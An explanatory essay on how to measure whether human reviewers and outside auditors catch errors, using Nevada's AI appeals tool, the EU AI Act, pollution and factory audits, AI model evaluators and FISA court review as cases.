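# Measuring Whether Human Oversight of Deployed AI Catches Errors

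## What human oversight of AI is, and what counts as catching an error

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, employers and welfare offices rely on it where a machine's mistake could lead to a missed diagnosis or the loss of a job or benefit, and a growing body of law requires it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, by monitoring the system and intervening when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. By the paper's standard, oversight is effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, so a person who approves everything is not an effective overseer, even if oversight is their assigned job.

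Harm that never happened is hard to count. It is easier, though still not easy, to measure how often the person checking a system catches its errors.

### In-line reviewers and external review bodies

An in-line reviewer is a person who must approve, change or reject an AI system's output before or soon after it takes effect. In Nevada, for example, a claimant who disputes a decision on unemployment benefits gets a hearing before a referee, a state employee who then has 30 days to issue a written ruling. The state's employment agency has bought a Google-run tool that uses the hearing record and relevant Nevada law to produce a ruling in about five minutes, and the referee must sign off on it. That review can add 10 to 30 minutes a case, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The contract requires the tool's decisions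 to be correct 90% of the time, as judged by state workers.

That 90% describes the tool. It allows a base error rate (the share of all outputs that are wrong before any human checks them) of up to 10%, and it leaves open how many of the wrong drafts a referee will stop. The agency's own account has the same gap. In the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award submission, officials stressed that referees keep complete authority over every decision. The results they listed were a turnaround time cut by up to 75%, federal timeliness benchmarks exceeded and better consistency between cases. They gave no figure for errors caught. (They also presented these as early results, although in March 2026 the tool's launch was still weeks away.)

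An external review body is an organisation outside the one it checks, such as an auditor, inspector, court, ethics board or AI evaluator. New York City's Local Law 144, enforceable since July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test those tools for bias every year and to post the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection checks that employers comply. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective", citing inaccurate compliance reviews and problems with how complaints were handled, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

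A blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, relays the Comptroller's figures. The department reviewed the bias audits posted by 32 companies and flagged one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems that the department had missed. If all 17 were real, the department caught about 6% of the problems found by the two reviews. Some of the 17 might not hold up if disputed, and the Comptroller's staff may have missed problems too. Still, without the second review, there would have been no way to estimate how many problems the first had missed.

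Gaube and colleagues make a related distinction between real-time oversight of single outputs and slower layers that work on aggregate data or enforce rules. Unlike an external review body, a slower layer can be inside the organisation that runs the AI (a hospital's own compliance officer, for example).

### From error to correction

An error has to get through four steps before anyone puts it right. Somebody has to review the case. The error has to be visible in the material that the reviewer sees. The reviewer has to recognise it and flag it. And the flag has to change the outcome. The first three steps multiply to give the detection rate, which is the share of all real errors that the reviewer flags:

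detection rate = coverage × visibility × recognition

Coverage is the share of all wrong outputs that reach a reviewer. Visibility is the share of those outputs whose error is visible in the material the reviewer has. Recognition is the share of visible errors that the reviewer flags. The detection rate is the product of these three. Multiplying it by the share of flagged errors whose outcome changes gives the share of all errors that somebody corrects.

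Coverage is the share of all errors, not of all cases, that reach a reviewer. Monitoring may take in every output or only selected samples, and some checks start only when an affected person asks for one, as the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg points out in a talk included in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues. A random tenth of the cases will contain roughly a tenth of the errors. A filter that picks out doubtful cases can do much better. If it sends a reviewer 1,000 of 10,000 cases, and those contain 150 of the 200 errors, coverage is 75%. A scheme that waits for complaints may do much worse, since the New York department received two complaints about hiring tools in two years.

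Nevada's tool also shows that some errors are easier to see than others. When the agency tested it on old appeals, the tool sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all of the appeal documents. (The agency's director says his staff have fixed both faults.) A referee who knows the law can spot a wrong statute in the draft, but the draft may read well even when the tool has neglected a document, and then the referee will notice only by remembering the hearing or opening the file.

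Recognition depends on the reviewer's skill, attention and willingness to object. Nevada state senator Skip Daly worried about this step: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

The fourth factor can be close to zero even when the others are high. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The case comes from *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor.

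Because the factors multiply, strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. If only half of the errors are visible, even a flawless reviewer catches only half. Gaube and colleagues similarly say that successful error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. Their list leaves out coverage, which is easy to overlook when the reviewer sees every case but severely limits detection when the reviewer sees few.

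### The four outcomes of a review

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, and 200 of them are wrong. A reviewer looks at all 10,000 and rejects 120, of which 60 were wrong and 60 were right.

| | AI decision wrong | AI decision right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects | 60 caught errors | 60 false flags | 120 |
| Reviewer approves | 140 misses | 9,740 correct approvals | 9,880 |
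| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

A miss is a real error that the reviewer saw, or should have seen, and let pass. A false flag is a correct output that the reviewer rejects or changes. The other rates follow from the table:

- The base error rate is 200 out of 10,000, or 2%.
- The detection rate is 60 out of 200, or 30%.
- The approval rate, the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer lets through unchanged, is 9,880 out of 10,000, or 98.8%. The override rate is the remaining 1.2%.
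- The escape rate, the share of passed outputs that are in fact wrong, is 140 out of 9,880, or about 1.4%.

The same reviewer looks very different depending on which of these numbers is used. The escape rate is only 1.4% mainly because the AI was right 98% of the time before review, so it is less reassuring than it looks. A perfect reviewer would have approved 98% of cases, so an approval rate of 98.8% is not in itself a sign of inattention. The reviewer also did far better than chance, since the 120 rejections caught 60 errors and 120 picked at random would have caught between two and three. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for separating a reviewer's skill from a readiness to reject, starts from this same table.

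If the decisions are yes-or-no and rejecting one means reversing it, the 60 false flags become 60 new errors. The organisation then has 200 wrong decisions, as many as before the review. The detection rate alone would not show that the total was unchanged.

Coverage in the example is 100%, so visibility times recognition must equal 30%. If every error was visible, the reviewer recognised 30% of them, and better training could in principle raise detection to 100%. If, say, only half were visible, the reviewer recognised 60% of those, and training could not raise detection above 50%. The money would then be better spent on showing the reviewer more of the file.

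Now consider what the organisation can see. Its logs hold 120 rejections and 9,880 approvals. If it sends someone back over the rejections, it learns that 60 of them were justified, which is the numerator of the detection rate. The denominator is the number of errors in the whole batch, and most of those errors sit unmarked among the approvals. The same log fits very different reviewers:

| Wrong decisions in the batch | Caught | Missed | Detection rate | Escape rate |
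|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 200 | 60 | 140 | 30% | 1.4% |
| 600 | 60 | 540 | 10% | 5.5% |

The organisation can't tell these rows apart from its records. A few misses will surface later, through an appeal or an accident, but somebody had the means and motive to contest those errors, and they may not resemble the rest. To learn the detection rate, the organisation has to gather more information about the cases it passed.

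Measuring whether reviewers catch errors also requires a standard for what counts as an error. In practice, people score a reviewer against a reference judgement, the best available verdict on whether a case was right, but that verdict can itself be disputed. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, give the example of a hiring tool whose provider treats a selection rate for any group below 80% of the best-performing group's rate as a sign of unfairness. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool picks three women and four men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the output is unfair by the provider's standard. The employer's reviewer may look at the same shortlist and judge the process fair, and a court applying EU discrimination law would not have to follow either of them. Whether a reviewer who approved the shortlist missed an error depends on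 whose standard supplies the reference judgement. Laux and Ruschemeier add that legal proceedings have no outside standard, because the only test of a court's decision is another court's decision. Any detection rate depends on the choice of reference judgement, so an honest report of the rate states that choice.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that covers uses such as hiring, education and access to essential services as well as AI inside regulated products. *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental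 rights. The system must reach the deployer, the organisation that uses it, in a form that enables the people assigned to oversight to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
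- stop it safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration and border control. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

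None of these duties applies yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

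Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and lists things the overseer must be able to do, but it sets no detection rate and no test for measuring one. Laux and Ruschemeier's article is about the oddest item on the list, automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It is the only psychological bias the Act names, and the legislative history doesn't explain why. The provider must make overseers aware of it, but the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning notice, which providers may be tempted to rely on, is not enough if the provider never checks whether it works, because Article 14 makes effectiveness the standard.

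A breach is hard to prove. One bad approval rarely shows bias, because anyone can make one mistake, and establishing a tendency takes many decisions and some knowledge of the right answers. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to fall back on expert witnesses, who might check time stamps for signs that reviewers were not paying attention. Standards bodies are still drafting the technical details.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also bears on human oversight, because it restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision where the lender relied decisively on it, even though a person could have decided otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer could fully comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions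 under data protection law. The EDPS advises deployers to presume that their decisions are automated wherever operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

### Whether people can do the job

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, made the best-known case against such rules in 2022. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and argued that they all rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively. He gathered evidence that people defer to wrong outputs and override right ones, and that remedies such as training or confidence scores help only inconsistently. Agencies also often buy an algorithm because they think it will outperform their staff, then appoint the staff to correct it. Green further argued that oversight rules do harm of their own, because the presence of a human lends legitimacy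 to a faulty system. He wanted institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before relying on them to do so.

The reply came from a group of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, accept that the evidence is mixed, but they point to studies in which operators did identify a system's errors, and they warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has said what would make it effective. Their own answer is that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

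- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives none, and neither does an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation to tell that a risk is present and which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can choose an action and carry it through. Someone watching a fleet of self-driving cars on a shift so dull that any normal person's mind would wander lacks this, through no fault of their own.
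- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk. A personnel manager whose job is to invite only the strongest candidates may be a poor guard against unfair shortlists, if fairness would mean inviting people who look weaker on paper.

Sterz and colleagues adopt an account on which causal power, self-control and epistemic access together amount to moral responsibility, so an overseer who lacks one of them is not properly to blame for the errors that get through. They compare Article 14 with their list and match the powers to override and to stop with causal power and self-control, and the duties about understanding and interpretation with epistemic access. They find almost no counterpart in the text for fitting intentions. They also note that Article 14 covers understanding the system's output but never mentions its input, which in Nevada would be the documents that the tool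 failed to use.

Green and his critics disagree less than they seem to. Green makes the empirical claim that nobody has shown people can do this, and a definition cannot refute it. The four conditions can show in advance that an arrangement will fail, because without causal power no flag leads to a correction, and without epistemic access the overseer cannot see the errors. They are much less able to show that an arrangement will work. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given setting needs. A Nevada referee might have full authority, the whole file, a clear head and the intention to get the case right, but somebody would still have to check the drafts the referee signed to find out whether the referee catches 30% of the wrong ones or 90%.

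## Independence: who chooses, pays and can dismiss the reviewer

A reviewer who recognises an error may still have a reason not to report it. External review bodies often have such a reason, because the organisation they check usually picks them, pays them and can replace them. Nobody can observe an auditor's motives directly, so economists studying pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat changed who hired the auditors and checked whether their reports changed.

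### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for highly polluting industrial plants. Each plant hired and paid its own audit firm, which had to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and to the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Even so, regulators, auditors and plant owners agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

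Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a trial with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants. A random draw put 233 of them into a reformed system, which differed from the ordinary one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
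- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report contained.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

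The other 240 plants continued to hire their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the same colleges to a sample of these plants, so both groups had a reference judgement. The auditors had no warning of these visits, which did not affect their pay.

Auditors in the ordinary system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For suspended particles in chimney smoke, they reported 73% of plants as being between 75% and 100% of the limit, which is low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention. Repeat measurements put only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit, compared with the 7% that auditors had reported over it. The clustering in the auditors' reports can't be explained by plant managers cleaning up just enough to pass, because the repeat measurements would then have clustered in the same range, and they did not.

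The reformed system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The published figures also allow a rough estimate of the detection rate, counting each reading over the limit as an error for the auditor to report:

| Share of all readings | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit, by repeat measurement | 44% | 38% |
| Over the limit, by the auditor's report | 16% | 33% |
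| Detection rate, at most | 35% | 86% |

The last row is the second row divided by the first. It is an upper bound, because some of the auditors' over-limit readings may have come from places where the repeat measurement found no violation. Even 35% would be a poor result for auditors whose only job was to measure and record pollution.

Some audit firms worked under both the old and reformed systems at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second), so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance when it worked under the reformed rules. The difference across all auditors was 15 points, so the reformed system's higher pay did not produce the effect by attracting better auditors. The extra income does not explain it either, because it would have helped a firm do better work at all its plants. A stricter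 comparison, which also subtracts the repeat measurements, gives a result in the same direction but is too imprecise to settle the matter alone. These firms knew how to measure pollution and did it honestly when the rules rewarded honesty, so better training would not have fixed the problem.

It is much harder to tell which of the four changes caused the improvement, because plants in the reformed group got all four together and 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. The changes also probably depend on one another. If nobody repeated the measurements, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. With repeat measurements alone, auditors would still compete for clients who prefer a lenient auditor. Random assignment would do little good if the fee were too low to pay for the laboratory. Two findings from outside the randomised comparison hint at which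 changes mattered. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to ordinary plants. Auditors who had recently had their readings repeated at an ordinary plant also became more accurate at ordinary plants, presumably because they realised that someone might check there too. Duflo and colleagues treat the second finding as tentative.

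Plant owners then cut pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the ordinary ones. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's enforcement pattern may explain this. It issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A few very dirty plants in the ordinary group also account for part of the average difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

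The same project also tested doubling government inspections from two a year to four. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the project's funder, gives preliminary results. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly.

### Who pays, and who comes back

Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditors to check working conditions in their suppliers' factories. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit listed 6.5 violations of rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. The brand paid for some audits, and the factory or its agent paid for others. The researchers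 compared audits of the same factory so that its lasting characteristics could not distort the result, and they adjusted for audit team size and the number of earlier audits.

When the factory or its agent paid, auditors reported 8% fewer violations, or about 5.9 instead of 6.5. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer. Teams whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses reported about one more violation than teams whose best-trained member had taken two. Graduate degrees made no detectable difference. All-male teams reported 6% to 7% fewer violations than all-female or mixed teams, a difference about as large as the one associated with who paid.

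These effects are small next to those in Gujarat, and the evidence is weaker. Nobody repeated the audits, so a lower count could in principle mean a better factory. Short and colleagues learned in interviews that brands did not decide who paid on the basis of a factory's record, but they couldn't rule out some hidden difference. Still, the gap in size makes sense because the brands nearly always decided which factories the auditors would visit, even when the factory paid, and the auditing company needed to keep the brands' trust. In Gujarat the plant chose the auditor, paid the bill and decided whether to hire the same firm again. The 8% may therefore be closer to the effect of the factory paying, separate from those other powers.

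### What the threat of losing a client does

A reviewed party that cannot change the fee can still take its business elsewhere. New York State requires emissions tests for cars, mostly done at private garages, and fixes the price. A garage that fails a car may lose the owner's repair work, which is worth far more than the test fee. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

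Garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by slightly less than a tenth of a percentage point. Since 93% of cars pass anyway, that means letting through roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. Other explanations are possible, since cars in crowded areas might be cleaner, and Bennett and colleagues tested for them in two ways. Garages that tested only their own organisation's fleet, and so had no customers to lose, were no more lenient when rivals were close. The effect also appeared almost entirely in cars built before 2001, for which the testing rules make it easier to hide a fault by clearing the car's stored error codes. For those cars, each rival raised the pass rate by a quarter of a percentage point.

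The small New York figure probably understates the problem. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) examines over 15 million inspections of older vehicles in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may operate in each local market. When a new competitor entered, the existing stations' overall pass rate rose by nearly ten percentage points. Their pass rate on the emissions test alone rose by about five points from 90%, so they were rejecting half as many polluting cars. Local air pollution rose by about 20%. The effect was largest where there had been a single station, and later entrants added little. That would explain the small effect in New York, where most drivers already had a choice of garages. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, a city with several competing firms, they also found almost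 no effect, even though other data from Chile's inspections show clear signs of cheating.

They would prefer to give each area to one station, with firms competing only for the contract. Failing that, they would keep several stations but assign each driver to one and make it hard to switch. That resembles the random assignment in Gujarat, since in both cases the reviewed party cannot choose a lenient reviewer.

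### The case for close contact

A reasonable argument against keeping reviewers at a distance is that someone who knows an organisation well knows where to look. Duflo and colleagues themselves suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better in complex settings, such as financial audits, where a newcomer needs time to learn the client's books. Managers at factory-auditing firms told Short and colleagues that sending the same person back makes an audit quicker and cheaper, and that experience teaches auditors tricks, such as how to tell that a factory uses child labour when no children are there that day.

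The factory data partly support this. Teams with longer-serving auditors reported more violations, though each extra year added less. But auditors can gain that general experience without visiting the same factory twice, and those who returned to a factory reported slightly fewer violations. The 4% is a net figure, so a returning auditor may well have known more about the factory and still reported less. The difference is also small and comes from checklist audits of factories. An AI company's systems take longer to learn than the items on a factory checklist, and none of these studies tests a case like that.

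The length of the relationship may matter less than who can end it. Gujarat's ordinary system already limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant, but auditors still filed false reports. A sole inspection station in Chile sees the same drivers for as long as it holds the contract, yet it is stricter than a station with rivals. A long fixed term that the reviewed party cannot cut short would keep the reviewer's expertise and remove much of the pressure on them. Reputation might also help, since an auditor known for accuracy should be worth more. Some evidence suggests that such auditors charged higher prices even in Gujarat, though reputation was clearly not enough to prevent false reports there.

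### How AI companies hire their evaluators

AI companies also use outside evaluators, mainly to test whether a new model is dangerous and whether its safeguards work. The companies describe the decision to use them as largely voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members develop the most advanced models, describes internal teams assessing a model's capabilities and safeguards, with third-party assessments that may support them "where appropriate". It lists "methodological independence" among the benefits of outside assessment, but an evaluator that chooses its own methods can still depend on the company for future work.

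The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked companies whether they had commissioned external tests before releasing a model. OpenAI named the American and British governments' AI Safety Institutes and three independent labs: METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Another company said it used outside organisations but preferred not to name them. Nobody outside that company can check whether those evaluators have a conflict of interest, such as also selling it other services. Some hospital accreditors, for example, sell consulting to the hospitals they accredit.

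OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. If a finding appears only there, the company decides how much of it the public reads. In a November 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI said that confidentiality and publication terms govern its work with outside testers, and it presented such testing as a protection against self-confirmation. Some secrecy is reasonable, since testers may handle unreleased models and security details. But a contract can let a company remove a password or a recipe for a weapon from a report without letting it remove the conclusion. A reader who learns only that an evaluator signed a confidentiality agreement cannot tell whether the company can remove conclusions too.

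There is less agreement on who should pay. According to a proposal in Tech Policy Press, philanthropy has helped to pay for independent assessments so far, but this funding is unpredictable and insufficient. Under the proposal, the leading AI companies would pool money in a common AI Assessment Fund, and the Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the first capital. Like Gujarat's central pool, this would break the link between one company's payment and one evaluator's verdict. But the Gujarat pool was combined with random assignment, repeat measurements and, later, pay for accuracy, and there is no evidence that it would have worked without them. It was also run by the researchers rather than the plants. If the AI companies collectively controlled the fund, an evaluator who embarrassed one of them might have reason to worry about how the others would react.

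An evaluator that takes no company money still needs the company's cooperation to test a model before release, and a company with no obligation to provide access can refuse next time. Losing access could affect a government institute or a charity much as losing a client affects a garage. Because there are only a handful of frontier companies, each one matters more to an evaluator than any single driver does to a garage.

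AI developers and governments are now both publishing guidance for this work. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways of designing valid tests, which OpenAI hopes will inform emerging standards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the European Union, Britain, Japan and the United States, has published its own best practice for third-party evaluators, which it regards as crucial to trusted adoption. Guidance on method is useful, but the Gujarat auditors already had a standard method, with the same equipment and procedures as the colleges that caught their misreporting.

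### Measuring independence

Claims that a reviewer is independent are hard to check, but the studies above suggest five quantities that someone with the right records could compute.

The simplest compares findings by who pays:

payer ratio = average findings when the reviewed party pays ÷ average findings when someone else pays

If payment made no difference, we would expect a ratio of 1. In the factory audits it was 0.92. The ratio should compare reviews of the same organisation, because otherwise a low ratio may only mean that better-run organisations pay for their own reviews. Violations per factory audit had a standard deviation of 5.6, so a simple comparison of two groups would need about 1,800 audits in each to detect an 8% difference reliably (with 80% power at the 5% significance level). Comparing each organisation with itself reduces that number, but AI evaluation is still far below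 that scale. There, the ratio could be used to detect a bias as large as Gujarat's, but not one as small as that in the factory audits.

Similarly, the fair way to test whether familiarity affects findings is to compare returning reviewers with new ones at the same point in the sequence of reviews. In factory audits, that difference was only 0.3 violations. Auditors found 2.8 fewer violations at a factory's fourth audit than at its first, after adjusting for whether the auditor was returning, presumably because managers fix things between visits. Simply plotting findings against years of contact would attribute that whole decline to familiarity.

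Bunching can be measured wherever reviewers report a number and a limit separates passing from failing:

excess bunching = reviewer's share of results just inside the limit − share found there by repeat measurement

For chimney particles in Gujarat, this difference was 73 − 19 = 54 percentage points in ordinary audits and 39 − 14 = 25 in reformed ones, so the reform roughly halved the bunching. Where nobody has repeated the measurements, a sudden drop in the number of results at the limit is still a warning. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found such a drop in vehicle emissions results, and found that when the state tightened its standard, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. For AI, one could collect the bias audits that New York employers have to post and check whether selection-rate ratios bunch just above the 80% fairness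 mark. Tests of whether a frontier model has crossed a danger threshold are too few for this, and many produce a verdict without a number.

Dismissals after adverse findings show whether honesty costs a reviewer work:

retention gap = share of reviewers kept on after a clean report − share kept on after an adverse one

Suppose AI companies commissioned 20 evaluations and rehired the evaluator after 11 of 12 clean reports but only 4 of 8 adverse ones. That is a gap of 42 percentage points, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in favour of clean reports about 6% of the time. For unpaid evaluators, losing early access to a company's models should count as not being rehired. A gap of zero is reassuring only if evaluators have issued adverse reports. Where reviewers have learned what clients want, as most had in Gujarat, clients have few adverse reports to punish.

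The last measure is the share of completed reviews whose findings the reviewer published, or was free to publish, without the reviewed party's consent. The contract terms matter more than the number of published reports, because a company with a veto may never have needed to use it, or may have used it without public knowledge. A right to remove specified secrets need not count as a veto if someone other than the company settles disputes over what is secret. The denominator must include reviews that never led to a public report, which requires a register of every evaluation a company commissions, with each entry made before the results are known. The share cannot be calculated for a company that will not name its evaluators.

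## Access to information: what the reviewer is able to see

Even an honest, independent reviewer can only flag errors that leave a trace in the material they see. In the earlier example, an AI system made 200 wrong decisions out of 10,000 and the reviewer caught 60. Suppose only 120 of the 200 errors left a trace in the file. A perfect reviewer would then catch 120, so detection could not exceed 60%. The actual reviewer caught 60 of the 120 visible errors, so recognition was 50%, while detection was 60 out of 200, or 30%.

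Better training and a better file would have different effects here. Training that raised recognition from 50% to 75% would bring the catch to 90 errors. A file that made all 200 errors visible would bring it to 100, provided the reviewer still recognised half of them. That may not hold, because a longer file takes longer to read and the newly visible errors may be harder to spot. But the limit itself is simple:

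detection rate ≤ coverage × visibility

Reviewers usually can't tell how much the file limits the errors they can catch, because a file that omits a damaging fact looks much like a file with nothing wrong in it. Someone has to compare the file with a fuller source to find the omission. The US Justice Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, did this for applications that a secret court had already approved.

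### A court that hears one side

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules on government requests to wiretap or search suspected spies and terrorists. The government must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Only the government appears before the judge, and generally nobody argues the other side later either.

*Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, a table compiled by the privacy group EPIC, lists about 33,700 applications to the court up to the end of 2012 and 12 rejections, some of them only partial. Press reports often cited the approval rate of over 99%. The court's presiding judge, Walton (2013), objected in letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee that this rate counted only final applications.

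Most of the court's work happens before that stage. The government normally sends a proposed application at least seven days ahead. A lawyer on the court's staff reads it, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge. The judge may then ask for more facts, shorten the surveillance, add conditions or call a hearing. The government can amend or drop the application, and sometimes drops one after learning that the judge would refuse it. Over three months in 2013, the court found that its questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters. Walton acknowledged that deciding whether a change is substantial, and whether the court alone caused it, can be a judgement call.

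Since 2016 the government's annual reports have included both ways of counting. The Department of Justice (2026) gives these figures for 2025:

| | Final applications | Proposed applications |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 250 | 257 |
| Approved as submitted | 242 | 157 |
| Modified | 8 | 82 |
| Denied in full or in part | none reported | 18 |

(The first column covers electronic surveillance, while the second also includes a few applications for physical searches alone. The 18 denials include applications that the government withdrew after learning that the court would not grant them as proposed.)

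The court's approval rate, the share of applications it lets through unchanged, is 97% by one count and 61% by the other. The second count suggests that the court reviews actively, though its questions mostly concern whether the facts in an application are enough to meet the legal test. It relies on the government's declaration for whether those facts are true.

The FBI adopted a procedure for checking its applications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 2001, in response to the court's concerns about errors in 75 applications. An agent must keep a "Woods File" containing a document to support every factual statement in the application, and a supervisor must review the file and sign a form. In December 2019 the Inspector General published a review of four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. He found 17 significant errors or omissions,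 according to WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI’s FISA Applications*. He concluded that the court had not received complete and accurate information, which affected its ability to evaluate probable cause.

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) examined whether the Page case was unusual. Auditors visited eight FBI offices to compare 29 approved applications with their Woods Files. The FBI could not find four of the files. For each of the other 25 applications, the auditors found statements that the file contradicted or did not clearly support, with an average of about 20 per application. After FBI lawyers searched the bureau's wider records, the Justice Department reported to the court 209 errors across 27 of the 29 applications.

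The Department considered four of the errors material. In one, the application included the target's statements of support for an organisation but omitted evidence that the target had made them to provoke a response from law enforcement. Most of the rest were smaller, such as wrong dates. One application described a target as returning from a country that posed a counterintelligence threat, but according to the file, the trip was to a different continent. A judge reading that sentence could not tell that it was wrong. A suspicious judge could have called a hearing, but the factual witness at a hearing comes from the agency seeking the order.

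The audit also gives a rough idea of how much each layer of evidence reveals. Of the 209 errors, 162 related to concerns that the auditors had raised from the Woods Files, and FBI lawyers found the other 47 when they looked further. The files therefore exposed about 78% of the known errors, though some of the 47 may belong to the applications whose files were missing. The true share is probably lower, because the auditors did not look for relevant facts that an application had left out, and comparing an application with its own supporting documents is a poor way to find those.

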